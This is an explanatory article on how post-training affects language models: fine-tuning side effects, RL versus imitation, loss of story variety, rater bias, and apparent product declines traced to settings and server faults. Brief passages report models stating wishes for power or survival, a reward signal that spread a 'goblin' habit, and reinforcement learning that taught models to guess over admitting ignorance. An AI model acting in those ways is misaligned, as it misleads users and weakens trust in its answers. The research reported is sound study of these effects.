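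A model can score lower without losing an ability. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which much of the drop came from shorter answers.

Han used supervised fine-tuning on 519 rewritten answers to make Qwen3.8-27B answer in shorter, plainer Korean. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the median length fell from more than 1,300 characters to 152. The training objective did not concern financial warnings. But when Han asked the models about investments, the share of required warnings they gave, such as a warning that the customer might lose the money, fell from 27.6 to 6.1 per cent according to the stricter of two automatic detectors.

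To test whether length was responsible, Han told both the original and restyled models how long their answers should be. At 400 or 800 characters, the restyled model included 3 to 5 points fewer warnings than the original, compared with about 22 points fewer when no length was set. At 100 or 200 characters there was no clear difference. Most of the warnings were therefore missing because the answers were short. But short answers can still contain warnings, since a version that Han trained on examples with warnings included 94.5 per cent of them and still wrote much shorter answers than the original.

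Whether the model forgot the warning or left it out makes no difference to an investor who never sees it, but it matters to the developer, because a lost ability may need retraining, while an instruction may be enough to change a habit. One caveat about the evidence is that Han couldn't confirm afterwards that each set of answers about investments came from the intended model, because the software had recorded only the name of the model it requested.

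Han's second test used 8,139 questions about social groups, with too little information given to answer them, so the correct response was "unknown". The original model wrongly picked an answer 18.6 per cent of the time. On average, this rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in three models trained on the short answers and fell by 1.5 points in three models trained on the same prompts with the original model's unedited answers. This 2.3-point gap was statistically clear, although only one of the three models trained on short answers differed clearly from the original.

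Fine-tuning itself didn't cause the rise, since changing only the text of the example answers turned it into a fall. To find out which feature of the text mattered, Han also trained on ordinary answers cut to the same length, and on short answers that kept their hedges and questions. Results for the first group fell between the other two, and results for the second varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. The effects are also small. In another test, compressing a model's weights to save memory raised the rate of wrongly answered questions by 3.1 points, more than any of the restyling runs did.

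Han cites Kotha and colleagues, who argue that a model that seems to have forgotten something after fine-tuning often still has the knowledge but infers a different task. The missing warnings fit this explanation, as does the finding that Anthropic's large models lost their advantage once the prompt contained examples. The routing errors fit it less well, because many of the later ones were valid labels for the wrong type of request, so the model had identified the task but still chose the wrong label.

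### Do larger models pay less?

Anthropic's 2022 results would be reassuring if they held generally, since companies mostly sell large models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how much training it takes to correct a fault in models of different sizes. For each correction, Canale trained a small set of weights added to seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and counted the examples needed to reach a fixed target. A correction qualified only if the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of its starting value.

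Canale describes the computing power needed as

B = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the cost of the correction grows more slowly than the model does.

| Fault | Target | α, with its interval | Cost when the model is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing common false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | × 0.9 |
| Stating a wish for power, wealth or survival | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 3 |
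| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 8 |

The first two faults became relatively easier to correct in larger models, but the result for sycophancy is too uncertain to classify. Much of the advantage came from the small end of the range, and leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raises the second exponent to 0.71. The first result is also partly due to large models starting with fewer false answers, which left less to correct.

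These exponents measure the effort of a correction and reflect the alignment tax only through the two-point limit on MMLU. Even so, the smallest model lost general knowledge during training, as Anthropic's small models did, and only one of its six runs on the first two faults reached the target within the limit.

Some corrections also reduced faults they weren't aimed at. Training against false answers reduced stated wishes for power and similar things by 16 points on average, and training against those wishes reduced false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy hardly affected either. Training against the first two faults may produce gradients that point in similar directions, like training on coding and on explaining bugs. But all the tests asked the model to choose between two lettered answers, and Canale notes that some of the improvement may come from learning that format.

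Post-training can make language models worse at predicting people's decisions, especially larger models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after post-training. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller again. The model from before post-training made better predictions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. This held across all 23 model families, and the advantage increased with model size.

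The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won about four times as often as they lost at predicting single-round games, and about twice as often at predicting choices between lotteries. They were also better at predicting the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training rewarding behaviour that people approve of. In a simple game people mostly play according to theory, but after several rounds they start to retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. A model trained towards approved behaviour predicts too little of this.

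The untuned models still won about five times as often as the tuned ones when both received identical prompts, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. The number of wins doesn't measure how much worse the predictions became. A company selling a chatbot might not mind the loss, but a social scientist who uses language models to simulate people in an experiment would. If two abilities only compete for weights, a bigger model may have room for both, but the extra size doesn't help if training changes the behaviour that the second task depends on.

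### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The training method may matter as well as the task. Supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards answers it would never have generated, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generated itself.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 20 per cent of the time and by method B 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Fine-tuning it on examples that all use method B will raise its use of B from 1 per cent to nearly 100. The KL divergence from the original model is then log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct solution can remove the failures and leave the two methods in their original proportions, with A at 95 per cent and B at 5. The divergence is then only log(1/0.21), or about 1.6 nats. Both models now solve every problem, but the one trained by reinforcement learning has changed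 much less.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that this is why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same score on the new task. In their experiments, models lost more of their earlier abilities the further they moved from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. If they are right, supervised fine-tuning should also do little damage when its examples resemble what the original model would have written.

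Han's early attempt at restyling used 2,992 examples and barely changed the model, because the examples were almost indistinguishable from its own answers. But the three later runs on the model's ordinary answers shifted its response to ambiguous questions by 1.5 points, more than the restyled answers did. Han didn't measure KL divergence, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that training on text close to a model's own can still have side effects.

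Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting. OpenAI saw InstructGPT's losses during RLHF, and Anthropic's small models got worse after reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. The argument compares two training methods that reach the same score on the new task, and it sets no limit on how far a model will move if a flawed reward keeps rising. Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a solution the model never produces. In the example, if the model had never used either way of solving the task, a developer would need to show it some solutions first.

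A model can pick up a noticeable habit with almost no KL divergence from the original model. If a word goes from appearing in 2 of every 10,000 answers to appearing in 6, the divergence is less than 0.0003 nats, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would soon hear about it from them.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a case of this kind with the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. The company checked the model's verbal habits and found that mentions of goblins had risen by 175 per cent and mentions of gremlins by 52 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase didn't look alarming, and the company found the cause only after the creatures became even more common in GPT-5.4.

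ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about science. It produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the personality with a separate reward signal. The company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the data sets it examined, the reward signal tended to score answers containing either word higher.

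OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit of mentioning the creatures also spread to answers given without those instructions. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in both settings. Shared weights could produce this pattern. Suppose training raises the log-odds that an answer mentions goblins by 1.1 in every context. If 2 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.02 per cent of the others mentioned goblins before training, the figures become about 6 and 0.06 per cent. Both rates roughly triple, but the second increase is too small to notice in a handful of conversations.

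The habit could then get into later models through their training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such answers learns the habit by imitation, even without the original reward. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

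The evidence for this account is fairly strong, since OpenAI could see which answers the reward favoured and follow the habit through training. But it doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so we don't know what share of the goblins came from that reward. The case also doesn't involve a measured loss of ability. The habit was easy to trace because staff could search for a few unusual words and count them. A tendency to sound too confident could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

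OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered its training data for creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees noticed the goblins while testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to keep them out.

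## Does better coding come at the cost of writing and professional work?

Late in 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator invited founders to build language models that write better. In the invitation, Y Combinator's Jared Friedman claimed that models had become worse at writing as they became better at coding and mathematics, because the rewards that improve code "actively flatten voice and style". *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reproduces the invitation, which contains no data. OpenAI has admitted that the writing of one of its models, GPT-5.2, suffered, but that doesn't show that coding rewards were the cause. To find the cause, researchers need experiments that change one part of the training and leave the rest alone.

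### Why code gets the heaviest training

A computer can run a program against its tests in seconds and compare a number with an answer key even faster. No comparable check exists for a short story or a legal opinion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, used about 105,000 prompts. If a model wrote eight stories for each prompt and an editor took five minutes to judge each one, the reading would take 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work, and would have to be repeated for the next model.

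People also disagree about prose. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people compared each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and their votes often split. Split votes give a reward model little to learn from. Professional judgement can be even harder to score, because a badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later.

Developers can therefore optimise harder for code and mathematics than for prose. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. This difference between tasks makes developers likely to neglect writing. Whether writing also gets worse in absolute terms depends on how training on checkable tasks affects the model's other abilities.

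### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote solutions, and the smaller one learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The researchers then tested both versions on mathematics and on tasks that the training hadn't covered.

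| Test | What it covers | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

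Both versions became far better at mathematics. The imitating model got worse on the other four tests, while the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all of them. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning and found that gains carried over to other tasks better in those trained by reinforcement learning. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is the stronger evidence.

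The imitating model probably didn't lose as much knowledge as the table suggests. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about half, and even the untrained model scored less. The imitating model's score of 2.3 per cent suggests that it mostly failed to give its answers in the format the marking program expected. That is still a fault in practice, but a developer might correct it with a few examples.

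The researchers' summary measure, the "transferability index", can also mislead. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics. A second imitating model, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, got an index of +741 for other reasoning tasks, although it had become worse at programming and at medical questions. Almost all of that figure comes from one planning test, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent. The index is so high because this large relative gain was divided by a small one in mathematics.

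Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. KL divergence from the original model was lower after reinforcement learning than after imitation, as *RL's Razor* would predict. Their measure of how far the model's internal activity shifted on each kind of task gives weaker support. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as IFEval and HaluEval, the shift was almost the same after imitation (38.2) as after reinforcement learning (36.9), even though the scores moved in opposite directions.

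This experiment is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers must damage other abilities. However, it included no fiction, and every test had answers that a program could mark.

### Following instructions and admitting ignorance

Reasoning training can make a model worse at following instructions and at recognising missing information. A lawyer would need the model to do both when asking for a contract summary that is under 200 words, has no bullet points, and identifies any questions the contract leaves open.

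In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added instructions to 420 mathematics problems, such as to answer in Chinese, avoid commas, or end with an exact phrase. Some problems combined two or three instructions, and a program checked whether the answer followed all of them. The researchers then trained several small Qwen models on mathematics, using imitation, reinforcement learning, or one after the other. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

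| Training | Problems on which the model followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for marking off its reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

These seemingly large losses are based on small counts. The starting model followed all the instructions on only 67 problems, which fell to 44 after reinforcement learning alone. For one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the same training reduced the number from 42 to 40, and the version with the bonus did slightly better than the original. Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent decline. The decline is clearest for training by imitation, as in Huan's experiment.

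The length of the reasoning seems to be part of the cause. These models write out their working before they answer, so the user's instructions may be thousands of words back when the answer begins. When the researchers repeated the instructions at the end of the working, the share of problems on which the larger Qwen3-32B followed all of them rose from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, so the model had not lost the ability to follow instructions. But its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent.

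Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the score but can't lower it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect with mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they couldn't answer. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave that reply to 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three also gave it less often after training, although none had given it often before.

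The researchers then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Suppose a model estimates that a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and would get it right with probability p if it is answerable. Saying "I don't know" earns q points on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − q)p. If p is one half, saying "I don't know" scores higher on average when q exceeds one third.

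After this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it did not know the answer to 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90 to 85 per cent. The smallest model hardly improved until unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the training data. The effect carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 per cent of those. But all five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the model may also have begun to decline factual questions it could have answered.

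A more complete reward repaired most of this damage. The original reward scored a wrong answer and an honest admission as equally bad, although few clients would see them that way.

### Where stories lose their variety

Writing can't be graded against an answer key, but researchers can measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. They usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings. Low variety matters more for stories than for arithmetic, where each problem has one correct answer.

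Karouzos and colleagues used this approach to find which stage of training reduces variety. The developers of Olmo 3 had released copies of the 7-billion-parameter model from each stage. One line, called Think, learned to reason from solutions written out by two other models. Another, called Instruct, learned from a broader mix of examples, with answers that had no written reasoning. A third set skipped imitation and preference training and went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mixture. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety.

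| Line | Imitation | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

On story prompts, 16 answers from the pre-trained model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories. This fell to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Their vocabulary became more varied, so the stories were similar but worded differently. A language model judge still preferred their stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning produced about as much variety in stories as the pre-trained model, and won about half of their comparisons with it.

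The most direct evidence on Friedman's explanation goes against it. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left stories about as varied and as good as before, while imitation and preference training made them better liked and more alike. Reinforcement learning did reduce the variety of answers to some of the tasks it rewarded. On school mathematics, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37 per cent of the original variety, probably because the model settled on one reliable method.

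The result comes from one small model, and a large company may use much more reinforcement learning. The models trained only by reinforcement learning also started without a polished style, so they had less polish to lose than a finished assistant. The judge may also have missed a flatness that a human editor would notice.

Imitation doesn't always reduce variety either. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model, whose answers had already become less varied, and recovered 40 per cent of the lost variety on a typical task, probably because its examples came from more sources. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that supervised fine-tuning can make answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

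The choice of preference algorithm may matter less than the data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, LLaMA-7B, with four preference methods, including DPO and ordinary RLHF. The four methods produced similar overall diversity scores. But the score averages one measure of word choice with two measures of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that vocabulary can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied, so the average may hide differences between the methods.

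### Raters' taste for the familiar

Preference training might narrow a model's writing because people prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and cites psychology findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read.

They add this bias to the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

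where r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ is again the starting model's probability for it, and α says how strongly raters favour typical text. Under a KL penalty with weight β, ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Substituting the reward turns this into

π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep the proportions they had before training. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and the common answers gain share from the rarer ones. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, γ is 3, and the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. A weaker KL penalty would raise γ and reduce variety further. Under these assumptions, variety would fall even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly, because its predictions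 would include their bias.

To test whether raters have this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* examines 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one that a pre-trained model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different pre-trained models. These estimates show that a bias exists, but not how much it narrows a model's writing, because they use the probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

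Some of what the formula counts as bias may instead be a reasonable judgement of quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear text may be more predictable. The distinction matters little for instructions but a lot for fiction, where readers may prefer each familiar story on its own and still tire of getting the same one every time.

Much of the variety seems to remain after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that just asking for many answers works about as well.

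### Are all models writing the same thing?

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were, both within each model and between models. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per model to each request. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, models overwhelmingly wrote that time is a river.

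Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers don't show the answers are unusually alike. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks beside the similarity of about 0.11 between randomly paired answers to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from Jiang's models that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

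Some of the effect remains after this correction, since Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 15 newer models in their own sample compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of answers. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect one but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

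Neither study shows that coding rewards, or any other part of post-training, caused the sameness. Showing this would require comparing the models with their earlier versions, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Models from different companies may also be alike because they were trained on much of the same text.

### Can another model judge the writing?

If the lack of an automatic check holds writing back, developers could try to build one. They can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the characters have distinct voices" and "the ending follows from the plot", and have a language model award points for each. This costs far less than paying editors, and separate criteria can score qualities that a single thumbs-up would combine. A lawyer could similarly list what a good memo must mention.

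The points are still a proxy for quality, because a criterion for vivid sensory detail also rewards a stale phrase about the smell of rain. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an earlier study that sorted language models' overused phrases into character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. Most of these could pass as detail or emphasis to a judge seeing them for the first time.

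A rubric that scores each story separately also can't measure repetition between stories. If one plot scores 9 out of 10 and five others score 8, the model gets the highest reward by writing the first plot every time. Only the KL penalty or a separate reward for variety counteracts this.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists earlier findings that model judges favour answers in a particular position, longer answers, and their own writing. Some of this apparent preference for their own writing is a preference for text that is easy for the judge to predict, whoever wrote it. One of the studies it cites found that a judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to the less predictable writing of human authors. Training a model on such a judge's ratings would reproduce the judge's preference for familiar text.

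In the paper's own results, however, post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. A developer who uses each new model to judge the next may therefore not narrow the standard with every generation, though the judge's original preferences remain a problem.

Rewarding unpredictable text directly would fail in a different way. Human writing is less predictable than a model's, but random text is even less predictable. Developers can make a model choose less probable words by raising a setting called the temperature, but according to research that the same paper cites, this is only weakly related to how novel people find the text and more strongly related to how incoherent it is.

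### What does specialising do to professional work?

Companies can also train a model directly on professional material, but this doesn't guarantee better results even within the same profession. When Yuan trained a model on analyses of company filings, it became much worse at sorting requests about those filings. Yuan used a narrow set of examples, though, and a broader set might have preserved more of the model's ability.

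Training on mathematics can also improve a model's professional knowledge. Huan's model scored 2.6 points higher on medical questions after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and slightly lower after imitation. Learning to check each step may help with a diagnosis as well as a proof. But the gain was small, and medical questions with fixed answers cover only part of a doctor's work. They don't test whether a model asks a patient about a missing symptom or admits that the case is unclear, and Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can weaken that kind of restraint.

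Mathematics offers a clearer comparison of specialised and general models than law or medicine, because the maker of the Qwen models published both kinds in the same generation. In Fu's tests, the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.7 per cent on mathematics before any reasoning training, and the general Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.6 per cent. But the specialised model followed every instruction on 9.8 per cent of problems, compared with 16.0 per cent for the general model. After both had the same imitation and reinforcement learning, the specialised model still scored higher in mathematics, with 40.7 per cent to the general model's 32.8.

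That advantage may not last. The chat-ready version of the specialist solved 46.9 per cent of Fu's problems when they carried no extra instructions. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size from the next generation, solved 69.5 per cent. When the problems did carry extra instructions, Qwen3-8B followed all of them four times as often. This isn't a fair test of specialisation, because Qwen3-8B had newer training and had also learned to reason at length. But a hospital or law firm choosing a model faces the same comparison, because a specialised model has to beat the latest general one to justify its cost.

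How much specialised training helps probably also depends on what the general model lacks. Training on professional examples can add a firm's own terminology or document formats, which no public text contains. It helps less with subjects that already featured heavily in the general model's training data, and it can still weaken abilities that the professional examples don't cover.

### Why most scores rise together

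If progress in code usually came at the expense of other abilities, models that are good at one thing should tend to be bad at others. Across benchmarks, the opposite is true. In 2025 Epoch AI applied a form of factor analysis to the scores of many models. This method looks for a small number of underlying quantities that can reproduce most of the differences in a large table of scores. In its simplest form, with two quantities, it assumes that

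score of model *m* on test *t* = average for *t* + aₜ · gₘ + bₜ · hₘ + error

where gₘ and hₘ describe the model, and aₜ and bₜ say how much each test depends on them. Epoch's largest component was a general one, which raised scores on nearly everything. A smaller second component separated models that are relatively strong at agentic tasks, meaning jobs that take several steps with software tools, from models that are relatively strong at mathematics and at interpreting images.

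The general component is good evidence that developers are not merely moving a fixed amount of ability from one subject to another. More computing power, more data and better methods have improved models on many tasks at once. Huan's reinforcement learning experiment shows a similar gain across tasks within a single model.

Coding and writing scores can both rise even when favouring one holds back the other. Suppose a model's coding score is g + h and its writing score is g − h, where g is the ability common to both and h is how far its developer favoured code. An old model with g = 50 and h = 0 scores 50 on both. A new one with g = 65 and h = 8 scores 73 on coding and 57 on writing. Both scores have risen, but writing would have reached 65 if the developer had not favoured code. With g still at 65 and h = 20, coding would reach 85 and writing would drop to 45. An analysis of many models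 from different years mostly measures the growth in g, which is much larger than any one developer's h.

The second component is weaker evidence of such a tilt than it seems. In principal component analysis, a common version of the method, if you multiply any two components' weights on each test, the products must add up to zero. If the first component has positive weights on every test, the second must therefore have some positive and some negative weights, whatever the data. So a pattern of "better at these, worse at those" appears even if no developer sacrificed one ability for another. The pattern describes how models differ after allowing for their general level, so a model can be relatively weak at mathematics and still be better at it than its predecessor.

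Epoch's second component has software-agent tasks at one end and mathematics problems at the other, and doesn't contrast code with prose either. Both kinds of task can be checked automatically, so the split may reflect which checkable tasks each company chose to train on.

Benchmark scores are also less informative about writing than about code, for the same reason that writing gets less training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research that found overall measures of creativity had stopped improving, and other work that found the gap between models and people depended on the task. If creativity has stopped improving while coding has improved rapidly, that would be better explained by neglect of writing than by damage from optimising for code.

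## How can a real decline be told from an apparent one?

Even as benchmark scores rise, people complain that a new model is worse than the old one, or that a model they use every day has become lazy or forgetful. AI companies have confirmed some of these complaints and traced them to causes other than training, so several other explanations need to be ruled out before blaming a decline on over-optimisation.

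| What else could explain it | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The company lowers the default amount of reasoning | Run both versions with the same instructions and the same amount of reasoning |
| Servers | A fault garbles some of the answers | Run one fixed version on different dates and servers |
| The test or judge | A new marking rule rejects answers that the old rule accepted | Mark both versions' answers again by the same rule |
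| Chance | The new version happens to get unusually hard questions | Give both versions the same questions, then repeat with new ones |
| Users' standards | An answer that impressed people last year now disappoints them | Show judges both versions' answers together, without names |

Most of these checks require a snapshot, a dated version of a model that does not change after release. A product name often refers to whatever version the company currently offers. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without changing its name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). ChatGPT could also select this model automatically for some requests. Someone who compared ChatGPT's answers from January and March might therefore have been comparing two different models.

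### The same model with different settings

Test scores depend heavily on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI first listed its GPT-5.6 Sol model at 5.5 per cent on a cybersecurity test and later at 11.5 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company said the higher figure reflected a level of reasoning it doesn't sell for that model. A customer who read the higher figure and then measured the lower one might wrongly conclude that Sol had lost half its ability.

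In spring 2026, many users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the software around the models:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic had lowered it because long reasoning sometimes made the tool seem frozen.
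- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The model forgot why it had made its changes, and it repeated itself.
- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told the models to write at most 25 words between uses of tools, and at most 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more.

None of these changes involved retraining a model or affected the API, the service through which developers send requests directly to a model. A researcher who tested the models through the API would have found nothing wrong, although Claude Code's users were right that the product had become worse.

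Anthropic's own tests missed the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the new length limits. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop. Outsiders have to trust the company's diagnosis, but they can check part of it themselves by running the same tasks through the product and the API. If only the product does worse, the cause is probably the software around the model.

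### Faults in the servers

A company runs copies of the same model on thousands of chips of several kinds, and a fault can affect only some of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults from August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai. The third sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results.

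Average scores can hide faults like these. The first initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests for Sonnet 4. If misdirected requests succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent (both figures are invented), the average would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but even that would lower the average by only 3.2 points.

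Some users had a much worse experience than average, while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go to the same server. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

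A serving fault starts and ends on particular dates, may affect only some servers, and goes away when engineers fix the software, whereas damage from training stays with the snapshot wherever it runs. Testers can therefore distinguish the two by repeating the same test on the same snapshot often enough to catch an intermittent fault.

Sometimes a long search finds no main cause. Tibo's team investigated similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by listing possible causes and testing them one at a time (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. They found no harm from two months of prompt changes or from two stray line breaks in the requests. One bug made answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

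People were also using Codex differently. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary. It was doing this in more sessions, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary. A user whose conversations grew longer could therefore get worse results from the same model.

We can infer little about later complaints from the lack of a large fault in 2025. In May 2026 the head of Codex said his team had fixed two faults that could explain a decline in GPT-5.5's performance there, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

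### When the test measures something else

A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026). Four days later its score was 53, because the firm had moved to a new version of the index, described in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. The revision also erased the five-point lead that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had held over Astra.

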